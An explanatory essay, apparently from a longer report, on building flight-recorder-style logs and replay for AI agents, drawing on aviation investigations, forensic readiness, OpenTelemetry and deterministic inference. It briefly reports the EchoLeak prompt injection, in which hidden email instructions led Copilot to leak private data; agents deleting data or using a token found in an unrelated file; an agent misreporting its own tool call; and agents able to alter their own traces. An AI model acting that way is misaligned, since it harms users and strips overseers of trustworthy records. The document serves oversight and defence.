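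No final report had appeared by early December 2026. ICAO's rules call for one within twelve months where possible, and the AAIB had expected a draft around October. On November 18, the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was at its "fag end". James (2026), in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, understood the government to mean that the report was two to three weeks away. But according to the Reuters story in Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026), the government asked only for a two-to-three-week adjournment.

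A cockpit camera might have shown whether a hand moved the switches. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders since 2000, but pilots' unions have opposed them. Video would greatly narrow the possibilities, although it could not show what a pilot was thinking.

### Investigators, secrecy and the power to change a fleet

Flight recorders depend on particular institutions to be useful. In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA regulates aviation, so the investigator can criticize the regulator. For example, the NTSB formally classified the FAA's response to its request for longer recordings as unacceptable.

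India's AAIB belongs to the civil aviation ministry, which also oversees the country's aviation regulator. The father of Flight 171's captain and a pilots' federation have asked the Supreme Court for a separate inquiry under a retired judge. International rules still provide some outside scrutiny, since the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may take part and the NTSB is due to receive the draft report. Nobody outside Amazon had a comparable right to read its postmortem on the deletion by its agent Kiro.

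Investigators also protect what they collect. The foreword to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB)'s *Preliminary Report* (2025) says the investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that the AAIB cited in court an "absolute statutory prohibition" on releasing cockpit recordings to the public or to an outside committee. The AAIB argued that disclosing such material could harm this investigation and later ones, presumably because people who expect their words to be made public will talk less.

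The families of the dead disagree. In The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026), Romin Vahora, who lost three relatives, asks how anyone can know that a summary is accurate without the raw data. Vahora also asks why the AAIB published part of the cockpit conversation if the law forbids it, and whether it did so to shift blame onto the pilots.

The second complaint is hard to dismiss. The AAIB paraphrased one exchange, which was enough for people to accuse the pilots, and withheld the rest, which the public would have needed to check the accusation. The AAIB told the court that stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to The Express Tribune. American practice is a reasonable compromise. The law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, but the NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant parts with its other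 factual findings.

The last institution is the power to act on a finding across every similar aircraft. The day after the Alaska Airlines blowout, the FAA grounded about 170 aircraft of the same design, before anyone knew the cause. Other action can be very slow. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and more than seven years passed between its request for 25-hour recorders and the final rule, with an act of Congress in between.

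### How much of aviation's safety is due to recorders

Nobody can isolate the effect of flight recorders on aviation safety. Flying is far safer than it was in the 1960s, but recorders spread at the same time as more reliable engines, better navigation, flight simulators, collision warnings and stricter regulation, and no country ran a controlled comparison of airliners with and without recorders.

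The FAA ran into this problem when it worked out the cost of the 25-hour rule. L3Harris, which makes recorders, estimated that refitting the existing fleet would bring $31 million a year in benefits. The FAA was about to mandate the equipment, and a benefit figure would have helped justify the rule, but it declined to use this one because it could not assume that later safety improvements would come solely from the voice recordings.

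Some of the rival explanations for safer flying, such as better training, depend partly on recorders. In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The voice recording showed that the other crew members had mentioned the fuel without pressing the point. The investigation helped establish crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to listen.

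Other investigations succeeded without recorders. British engineers explained the Comet crashes by repeatedly pressurizing a fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked. Investigators traced the Alaska Airlines blowout to missing bolts. Mechanical failures leave physical traces like these, but a crew's misunderstanding usually doesn't, and an agent's mistakes are more like the crew's.

Recordings of uneventful flights can also help prevent accidents. The NTSB argues that airlines can improve training and procedures before an accident happens by reviewing their safety data without punishing anyone. In 2010 it asked the FAA to make such reviews routine, and in 2023 it closed the request as unmet. Using recorders for prevention weakens the assumption, common in the dispute over agents, that one must choose between prevention and records.

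Flight recorders probably helped the aviation industry choose the right fixes, especially for failures of judgment and communication. The records would not have made anyone safer without the engineers, trainers and regulators who made those fixes.

### From cockpits to robots and agents

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could establish how and why the machine caused an accident. "Ethical" refers to accountability, and the box makes no moral judgments. They also argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

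In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft standard for recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people. It covers sensors, actuators (the parts that move) and control decisions, and it allows the recorder to be either a separate device or a software module. A software module is cheaper but lacks the physical separation that protects a flight recorder. An investigator also learns less from an agent's logged decisions than from a conventional robot's. A robot's control program often chooses among options that its programmers wrote, so an entry such as "chose to stop" can lead an investigator to a particular rule in the code. A language model has no such rule, so the investigator needs the context the model was working from.

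Agents are easier to record and investigate than aircraft in several ways. Every copy of a model version is identical, and customers of the same platform share its faults, so a finding from one incident can protect all of them. For example, acting on the earlier customer's loss at Railway could have protected PocketOS. A 12-step run like the refund might produce a megabyte of text, which costs far less than a cent a year to store. The recording can also be more complete, because everything the model receives is already digital, whereas no device captures everything a pilot sees. Investigators can also rerun the agent with one input changed, which is impossible with a crew that died in a crash.

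The fast turnover of models weakens the analogy. An aircraft design flies for decades, so a lesson that takes two years to learn still applies to planes in service. Developers replace models within months, and the companies that deploy them change instructions and tools even more often. If the shop's investigators took as long as India's, a finding that the model tends to read bare numbers as dollars might concern a model that nobody still used, while a finding that the lookup tool returns amounts without a unit would be useful for as long as the tool was. Records of the harness and tools are therefore likely to stay useful longer than conclusions about a model's habits.

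Privacy is a bigger problem for agents than for aircraft. A cockpit voice recorder captures a few professionals at work who know they are being recorded. The refund agent's trace contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, and the company that holds it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding. Aviation sends its recordings to an outside investigator with legal duties of confidentiality. Companies that run agents have no obvious equivalent, so some researchers have called for one.

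The greatest difference is that an agent may be able to alter its own record. A pilot can stop a recorder, but an agent with a command shell on the machine that stores its trace could edit or delete the trace. It might do so without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting old traces when asked to free up disk space. Many harnesses also shorten or summarize a run's history to fit it into the model's context, which makes the context a poor record of the agent's earlier steps. A flight recorder avoids both problems because it sits outside the systems it records and sends nothing back to them. A harness can do much the same by writing a second copy of each step, as it happens, to storage that the agent has no permission to access.

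## Choosing what to record

A protected copy of the trace helps an investigator only if the harness recorded the right things. Computer security had this problem long before AI agents. People investigating break-ins kept finding that nobody had saved the logs they needed, and forensic readiness developed in response.

### Working back from plausible incidents

*Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) aims to get as much usable evidence as possible from an incident while spending as little as possible on investigating it. The second aim reflects how slow investigations are. Tan helped judge a contest in which 13 participants examined disk copies from a computer that intruders had broken into. The intruders were on the machine for about two hours, but working out what they had done took 40 hours on average, not counting the time to copy the disks or repair the system. Tan suggests that one good lead,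 such as the time of an alarm, can halve a long investigation.

"What is not logged is lost," Tan wrote, but the same passage warns that logging everything can leave a mess that nobody can manage. Robert Rowlingson offered a way to choose in *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004). An organization first defines the situations in which it might need digital evidence, then finds out what evidence is available, then decides what to collect. The other seven steps cover secure collection, storage, monitoring, when to open a formal investigation, staff training, documentation and legal review. For an agent deployment, the ten steps reduce to something like this, with a rehearsal added at the end:

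1. List the incidents that could plausibly happen.
2. For each one, write down what an investigator would have to find out.
3. Name the record that would settle each question.
4. Check whether that record exists, who holds it and how soon it disappears.
5. Start keeping whatever is missing, then stage one of the incidents and try to investigate it.

The shop in the refund example might produce a list like this one:

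| Incident | Hard question | Record that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent refunds the wrong amount | Where did the number come from, and did anything in view give its unit? | The context at the refund call, including the tool descriptions |
| A customer hides an instruction in a request | Did the instruction reach the model before it acted? | The same context, with its parts in order |
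| The agent deletes an order | What allowed it to? | The credential, its permissions and how the agent obtained it |
| Many refunds go wrong from one Tuesday onward | What changed that day? | Dated versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools |

People only list incidents they can imagine, which is the obvious weakness of this method. A shop that had foreseen the mix-up between cents and dollars would have fixed the lookup tool. But the incidents in the first two rows require the same record, as would many that nobody thought to list. A short list of varied incidents is therefore probably enough to identify most of the records worth keeping.

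### What each kind of cause requires

A designer can check the list by starting from causes instead of incidents. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause, and each calls for different information.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Information that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, the harness | Those instructions, logs from each part of the harness, system documentation, change logs |
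| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The user's request, web pages and documents the agent read, tool versions, tool instructions, tool errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | The chain of thought, the model's answers and its actions |

The chain of thought, answers and actions can also help with the first two kinds. "Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in what an agent does, and the framework doesn't depend on agents thinking as people do.

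Ezell and colleagues do not count the outside information an agent read as evidence about cognitive errors, which seems too narrow. The shop's lookup tool returned "8420" with no unit, so at least part of the fault lies with the tool. If it had returned "8420 cents", the agent would have misread a clear result. An investigator can't tell these two cases apart without the tool's result, however much of the chain of thought survives.

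EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how missing information can limit an investigation. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. From public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They wanted the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the change logs for Microsoft's defenses. The change logs would also help an investigator judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

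They recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model. One of their examples is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal. If the harness passed along only the first hundred lines, a log of the model's inputs would contain only those lines. An investigator needs both the tool's full output and the part that reached the model.

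Some useful information lies outside the run. Change logs are one example, and the repair paperwork missing at Boeing would have served the same purpose in the Alaska Airlines investigation. Another is the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The refund agent's trace might contain a successful call to the refund tool, but only the payment system's balance before and after the call would confirm that the money moved.

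### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

Deployments rarely keep all of this. The best evidence of what an ordinary deployment leaves behind comes from Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw. They installed the assistant on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and saved an image of the disk after each. Comparing consecutive images let them link each changed file to the task that changed it. They sorted the evidence into five "planes", each covering one aspect of an agent.

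| Plane | What they recovered | What was missing or uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and cognition | Whatever reasoning text the model's provider returned | The full reasoning, where the provider returned only a summary |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files and dated backups of earlier settings | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files and notes about the user | Which version of each file the model saw at a given step |
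| Communication and I/O | Messages, attachments and times | Sender details on some channels |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls with their arguments and results, and scheduled jobs | Anything visible only in main memory or network traffic, which they did not examine |

Conversation transcripts were the most informative source. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, so an investigator can match each call to its result with certainty. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw renames the transcript and leaves it on disk.

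Such records would be fairly useful to someone investigating the refund. The transcript would contain the "8420" from step 4 and the $8,420 from step 9. It would not contain the refund tool's description, so the investigator could not confirm whether the model had been told that the tool used dollars. OpenClaw's runtime logs sometimes listed the tools available to the model, but they did not link the list to a conversation. OpenClaw also deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so the relevant logs would probably be gone by the time the shop noticed its loss.

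Gruber and Hilgert could recover older versions of a memory file if the agent had read or edited it through a tool, because the transcript then contained the text. If the user had edited the file directly, the transcript did not record the change. The transcript also marks where OpenClaw condensed a long conversation, but investigators must still work out what was in the model's context afterwards.

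These findings come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the program changes quickly. OpenClaw may also be a fairly good case for reconstruction. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. The investigators in that study recovered neither the models' reasoning nor a structured record of tool calls, but they had not looked for reasoning, and AutoGen had dropped the relevant logging feature.

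### What disappears first

Investigators examining an ordinary computer collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a practice set out in RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002. For example, they copy the computer's memory before its disk, because memory is lost when the power goes off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, with nine layers from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived.

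| Layer | What its survival depends on |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Memory of the chips running the model | Special instruments, installed beforehand |
| 2. The assembled context | Whether the harness or server saves it before the request ends |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Whether someone is already capturing them |
| 4. Main memory of the machine running the harness | Someone copying it while the process is still running |
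| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Whether anyone switched logging on |
| 6. The document store that the agent searches | Whether anyone has since changed the documents |
| 7. Saved traces and the agent's memory | Whether the harness writes them |
| 8. The model's weights (its trained parameters) | The developer keeping that version |
| 9. Training data and history | The developer keeping them |

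An investigator who arrives after the incident can recover almost nothing from the first three layers. A designer can use the same order to decide what to capture in advance. The assembled context is a strong candidate because it disappears as soon as the request ends, but the harness already has it as plain text and can save it at almost no cost. If the shop used a model through a provider's API, it could not capture the chips' memory at all.

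Durable evidence such as weights and training data may last for years, but a company that rents a model never holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the party first harmed by an incident often can't get the evidence most likely to explain it. A provider may also update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that ties an observed action to the exact model and settings that produced it. There is no standard way to do this, so the shop has to rely on the version name that the provider returns.

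Configuration files can stay on disk for a long time, but people overwrite them. OpenClaw keeps dated backups, so an investigator can find the last one saved before an incident and infer that its settings were in force. Recording the configuration version at every step is better because the investigator then doesn't have to infer which one was in use.

An agent's records should include the text the model read, not only a pointer to it. The Agent Execution Record, a format proposed by Vispute and Kadam, includes the identifiers of the passages an agent retrieved and their total length. If someone edits a passage the next day, an investigator who looks it up by its identifier will find text the model never saw. The identifier is still useful for finding other runs that used the same passage.

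### The fields for one step

A team that already collects data about its software will probably start from an existing standard. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running programs. Its basic unit, the span, describes one operation, with start and end times and usually a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what tracing software should record about model calls and tool use, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for agents.

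The table lists the fields an investigator would want for a single step, using step 9 of the refund as an example. "Opt-in" means the software leaves the field empty unless someone switches it on.

| Field | Value at step 9 | Recorded by default under OpenTelemetry's conventions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact context | Instructions, tool descriptions, the request and earlier results, in order | No, opt-in |
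| Model version | The exact name the provider returned | Yes, if available |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, and the random seed if the request had one | Yes |
| Harness version | Versions of the code, instructions and tool set | Partly, as an agent version |
| Tool arguments | Order 5512, amount 8420.00 | No, opt-in |
| Full tool result | Everything the payment service returned | No, opt-in |
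| Identity | The agent, the run and the person it acted for | Partly, as an agent ID and a conversation ID |
| Permission used | The credential's ID, what it allowed and any approval | No dedicated field |
| Parent agent | The agent that delegated the task, or none | Partly, through links between spans |
| Time | Start and end | Yes |

Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. They matter mainly for rerunning a step, which also has other requirements.

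With the default settings, the shop would get the tool names in order, the model, the temperature, the length of each input and the times. It might also get the tool descriptions, which the conventions recommend recording when a tool runs. It would not get the "8420" or the $8,420, so the record would fall short of even the second rung of the ladder. A company could therefore adopt the standard in full and see detailed traces on its dashboards, but still be unable to tell how much money its agent had sent.

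OpenTelemetry leaves content out because prompts and results are large and often contain personal information. For production systems, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. This suits the shop, whose engineers could then study slow or failing calls without access to customers' messages. But the page still lists a common format for the reference as future work, so each team has to devise its own. The fields may also change. The conventions have the status "Development", and according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved them to a separate repository and stopped maintaining the old page.

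Recording permission requires the most work beyond the standard. Vispute and Kadam's format is a starting point. In their example, the record for an agent that diagnoses database faults includes the team that delegated the task, the access policy that allowed it, the scope of the permission (read-only access to monitoring data for payments) and the chain from the automatic trigger to the agent. Ezell and colleagues would add whether the agent got access through a credential that a user or developer supplied, or by creating its own account. That field would have mattered at PocketOS, where the agent used a valid token it had found in an unrelated file. The shop should record an identifier for the credential, never the secret itself, because anyone who stole a trace containing secrets could use them to gain access.

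Some fields are easy to fill in badly:

- *Tool arguments* should come from the request as it left the harness, not from the agent's description of it. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported searching the region "Montreal" when the call it sent specified "Ashburn".
- *Harness version* is useful only if someone keeps what the version number refers to. "Refund agent 2.3" doesn't help after a developer has overwritten the instructions that made up version 2.3.
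- *Time* should come from synchronized clocks and use one time zone. Tan recommended Greenwich Mean Time for this reason in 2001. If the shop's clock is three minutes off, matching an agent's call to a line in the payment company's log becomes guesswork on a busy day.
- *Chain of thought* belongs in the record of the model's output when the provider returns it. The harness should note whether the text is complete or a summary, because an investigator might otherwise treat a gap in a summary as a gap in the reasoning.

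### How much storage this takes

Exact context is the largest field by far. Suppose the context in the refund run starts at 20,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) and grows steadily to 40,000, so that the 12 model calls average 30,000. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so storing every context whole takes 12 × 30,000 × 4 bytes, or 1.44 MB. But each context is mostly the previous one with a little added. If the harness records the first context and then only the additions, it stores 40,000 tokens in total, or 0.16 MB.

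| | Every context stored whole | Additions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 1.44 MB | 0.16 MB |
| One day, at 10,000 runs | 14.4 GB | 1.6 GB |
| One year | 5.3 TB | 0.58 TB |

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year of records costs about $105 a month when the shop records whole contexts and $12 a month when it records only additions. Both are much less than the $8,336 the shop overpaid in a single refund.

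Vispute and Kadam estimate a similar difference. For an idealized ten-step run, they estimate that repeated snapshots of the agent's whole state take up about 560 KB, while their own format takes up between 25 and 130 KB, which is 4 to 22 times smaller. They call these figures preliminary, and the comparison isn't quite like for like because their format can leave out raw text that the snapshots contain.

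Storing only additions works as long as the context only grows. When a harness condenses the history, it replaces old text, so the stored additions no longer reproduce the context. The harness then has to store the new context in full and record additions from there. It can also save a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, of the complete context at each step. A common kind of hash takes 32 bytes, so 12 of them add less than half a kilobyte. An investigator who rebuilds the context for step 9 can compare its hash with the saved one to confirm that the rebuilt context matches what the harness sent.

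Records can take much more storage when an agent handles more than text. If an agent controls a browser and takes a 500 KB screenshot at each of 12 steps, the images come to 6 MB per run, nearly 40 times the text. Full tool results can be even larger, since a database query might return a gigabyte of which only one page reaches the model. For such results, a team may have to store only the query, a hash of the full result and the part that reached the model.

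### Recording everything, a sample or only some runs

Many teams reduce the volume by sampling, which means keeping a random fraction of traces. This works well for questions about typical behavior, such as how long a refund takes, but badly for incidents, because an investigator needs one particular run, which may have been discarded.

Suppose one refund run in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. At 10,000 runs a day, the shop has such a failure about every ten days. Keeping only 1% of its traces would save almost all of the $12 a month, but the shop would then capture the trace of a failed run only about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

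Using a better rule at the start of a run to decide whether to record it doesn't help much. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available when software decides whether to keep a span for a model call: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The faulty refund would have the same values for all of these as the other 9,999 runs that day.

The alternative is to hold each trace until the run ends and keep it only if it meets some condition. The usual condition is an error, but the refund run had none because every tool returned a success status. A rule that kept any run with a refund above $1,000 would have preserved the trace, but anyone who had thought of that rule could have capped refunds at $1,000 instead and stopped the payment. Rules based on signs of trouble tend to preserve the incidents that a team has already foreseen.

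It is better to save the context permanently as soon as the agent calls a tool that moves money, deletes data, changes permissions or sends something outside the company. The harness can hold the context in temporary storage until then. This rule doesn't require anyone to recognize that the action is wrong. It would save the context of every refund run, but not of a run that only looked up opening hours.

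The shop is small enough that even that saving is unnecessary, and it should keep the text of every run. Selecting runs makes more sense at higher volumes. A company with 100 million such runs a day would accumulate about 5.8 petabytes a year from additions alone, which would cost roughly $117,000 a month by the end of the year. It might reasonably keep full text only for runs with consequential actions and a sample of the rest. It would then have little chance of investigating a harmful answer, such as bad advice to a customer, from a run that took no consequential action.

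Triggers are also useful for bulky extra data. A harness might save screenshots only around a purchase, or copy a database table just before a deletion. OpenTelemetry's conventions similarly let a team attach its own code for storing content, and that code should run whether or not the sampling process keeps the span. The shop could therefore keep 1% of its performance data and still have the context of every refund.

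Tan worried about the hours people spend dealing with the logs as well as the cost of storage. Those hours depend more on how easily a team can find one run than on how much it stores. The finance team that spots an $8,420 refund will start with an order number, so the shop needs an index that links order 5512 to the run and the run to step 9. Storing more text also means protecting more personal information, which affects how long the shop should keep the text and who may read it.

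## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

A team that keeps the full text of every run already has most of what it needs to replay one. During a replay, the harness runs again but takes the model's answers and the tools' results from the record. An investigator can stop at any step and see exactly what the harness was about to send. Programmers developed this technique for ordinary software long before AI agents existed.

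### Replaying ordinary programs

A processor that starts from the same data and follows the same instructions almost always produces the same result. When two runs of a program differ, the cause is usually an outside input, such as a network message, a clock reading or a random number. Another common cause is scheduling, because the operating system may switch between the program's threads (sequences of instructions that share memory) at different moments in each run. A recorder only has to save these nondeterministic inputs, because the computer can recompute everything else.

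The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, works this way. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system. When the program requests something from the operating system, such as the contents of a file, rr saves the result. During replay, rr intercepts the request, copies the saved result into the program's memory and lets the program continue. The request never reaches the operating system, so a replayed program can't change a file. Threads that compete for the same memory would also make runs vary, so rr runs one thread at a time and records each switch.

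Recording with rr made four of the five workloads that O'Callahan and colleagues tested take between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long. The fifth, a software build that started 2,430 mostly short-lived processes, took 7.85 times as long, partly because rr kept it from using several processor cores at once. A harness spends most of its time waiting for model output, so recording should slow it down far less than it slowed the build.

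### Putting events in order across machines

Replay gets harder when a run involves several computers. *Replay Debugging for Distributed Applications* (Geels, Altekar and colleagues, 2006) presents liblog, a tool that records programs spread across a network. It saves the contents of every incoming message, so a developer can replay the receiving program without the sender. Replaying several programs together also requires knowing the order of events, but the clocks on different machines rarely agree.

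To keep messages in order during a replay, liblog uses Lamport clocks, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it with every event and attaches the current value to each message it sends. A machine that receives a higher value than its own moves its counter past that value. Suppose a coordinating agent's counter is at 41 when it asks an agent on another machine, whose counter is at 12, to make a refund. The second machine's counter jumps to 42, so everything it does in response has a higher number than the request. Replaying events in numerical order therefore never shows a message arriving before it was sent. If no chain of messages connects two events, though, you can't tell from their numbers which happened first.

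Liblog's clock value takes 8 bytes per message. Intercepting a call to the system library added at least a microsecond, and the maximum rate at which a program could send small packets fell by about 18%. The team's own networking software produced 3 to 6 MB of logs an hour. With liblog, the team found bugs it had missed for months, including code that read the clock twice in one comparison and assumed both readings would be the same. A year later, *Friday*, by Geels, Altekar and colleagues, combined this kind of replay with a simple language for describing conditions that span several machines.

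A message that passes through a machine without liblog loses its counter value. Agents that communicate through an outside service, such as a ticketing system that discards fields it doesn't recognize, would have the same problem.

### Replaying an agent

For an agent, the natural boundary runs around the harness. The model and the tools lie outside it, and their responses are the inputs most likely to vary. Two designs from 2026 record at this boundary: SymTrace, which Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Repair or Resample?*, and ActiveGraph, from Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026). Reduced to essentials, the method looks like this:

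```
record(request):
    response = call(request)            # the real model or tool
    log.append(hash(request), response)
    return response

replay(request):
    entry = log.next()
    if entry is missing or hash(request) != entry.hash:
        stop("first mismatch")
    return entry.response               # no real call
```

The hash has to cover the whole request. In ActiveGraph, the hash of a model request covers the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool descriptions and the required output format. The hash of a tool request covers the tool's name and arguments.

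A request's position in the log matters as well as its hash. If an agent checks twice whether a parcel has arrived and gets "no" and then "yes", both requests have the same hash, and a lookup by hash alone could return the wrong answer. SymTrace therefore checks each request's position and content against the next log entry. If they don't match, it stops rather than searching later entries for one that does.

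In the refund example, the replay starts with the customer's original request and the same version of the harness. The harness assembles the context for step 1, its hash matches the recorded one, and the log supplies the model's recorded answer. At step 4, the harness requests the amount paid and receives the stored "8420". At step 9, it prepares a refund of 8420.00 for order 5512. That request also matches, so the harness receives the stored success message and no refund is issued. The replay reaches step 12 without calling the model or any tool.

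If the shop has stored every context, an investigator learns little more from replaying the run than from reading the trace. Replay is more useful when a harness assembles its contexts and then discards them, as OpenClaw does, because running the harness again can rebuild them. This works only if the harness's other inputs, such as the agent's memory files, have also survived.

A replay that stops early can also be informative. Suppose a developer has added "amounts are in cents" to the lookup tool's description since the incident. The description is part of every model request, so the replay would stop at step 1, and the investigator would learn that the harness has changed since it issued the refund.

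ActiveGraph records calls and also computes the agent's state from the log by applying the logged events in order, a pattern called event sourcing. Every change to the state therefore has a log entry, whereas in most harnesses the state can change without one. In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researched three companies and produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave byte-identical logs, but the model's answers came from saved files both times, so this tested the record-keeping and not a live agent. A team has to build its agent on ActiveGraph to get these benefits, whereas SymTrace attaches to existing frameworks. The shop could get most of the value by wrapping the two functions in its harness that call the model and the tools.

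### When an exact replay is possible

Luan and colleagues list four conditions for their guarantee:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original run.
- The harness behaves deterministically once it has the same state and inputs.
- The record includes every outside input that affects the agent's state, and the order in which parallel work finished.
- The replay checks each request before it returns a stored response.

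The model itself doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it.

Hidden inputs can easily break these conditions. If the shop's harness writes today's date into the instructions, a December replay of a run from November 3 will stop at step 1. The harness should read the clock through a function that logs the value and returns the logged value during replay. Under Nakajima's rules, an agent's code must not read the clock, draw random numbers or generate identifiers directly. Nothing enforces the rules while the agent runs, so a violation shows up only when someone replays the run or branches from it.

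ActiveGraph offers two replay modes. Strict mode runs the agent's code again, compares each event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. Permissive mode, the default for loading a run, uses the stored response wherever a request matches and makes a new model call where the request has changed. Permissive mode suits a developer who has edited one instruction and wants to see the effect. An investigator should use strict mode, because a permissive replay can mix evidence from the incident with text the model generated during the replay. If a harness also made new tool calls when requests changed, a changed refund request could reach the real payment service.

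Strict replay is a very good test of whether a log is complete, and a team can run it before anything goes wrong. Nakajima calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible, which is slightly too strong, since code that behaves differently only on Sundays will pass on a Tuesday. The shop could replay a few of the previous day's runs every night and treat any mismatch as a sign that the harness is failing to record something.

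### Why calling the model again is not replay

Replaying a run requires the model's saved outputs as well as its inputs, because the model may answer differently if it is sent the same inputs again. Models normally choose each token partly at random. Hosted models still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though that setting makes the model always choose the most probable token.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

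The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server handles many requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics chips, or GPUs) divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a calculation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also matter, and that small rounding differences early in a chain of thought can grow until the final answer changes.

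Small chances of a difference add up over a run. If each model call repeats exactly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 50-call run repeats exactly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For the 12-call refund run, the probability is about 0.89. For long answers, 0.99 is much too high, since the most common answer about Feynman appeared only 78 times in 1,000. Short tool calls probably repeat much more often, and many changes in wording don't affect what an agent does.

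Rerunning an agent often changes the outcome as well as the wording. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and repeated each one three times with the same settings, including a temperature of zero. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed. The websites may have caused some of the variation, but an investigator rerunning an agent would face the same problem. If the shop reran the refund and the customer got $84.20, that wouldn't show that the fault had gone away.

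A provider can also change the model behind a name without telling its customers. Luan and colleagues requested a model called `deepseek-v4-flash`, but their records don't show which revision the server ran. After such a change, any new answers come from a different model from the one involved in the incident, while a stored response preserves what the original model returned.

### What deterministic models cost

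Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix: batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some optimization.

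Later estimates of how much determinism slows a system vary widely. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), making one of the 11 requests a server was handling deterministic cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74%. But *EigenAI* (2026) reports that custom kernels for one family of GPUs added only about 1.8% to response time. The hardware, models and baselines differ, so the figures mainly suggest that careful engineering matters a great deal. *CoRun* reduces the slowdown by padding every batch to the same size while the model is generating text, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels add numbers in the same order each time. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

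The deterministic modes in popular serving software are not fully reliable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. vLLM's mode matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but both modes produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. For example, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons when the server split a prompt into chunks of different sizes. A difference in scores doesn't always change the text, so a reader would notice mismatches less often than these results suggest. The paper's own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

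Even a perfect deterministic server repeats its answers only with the same model, hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about other chips or kernel versions. An investigator would need the provider to have kept the old model and a matching machine, and a team that rents its model can't arrange either. Replay is easier for a team that runs its own model. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) observed exact repeats from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

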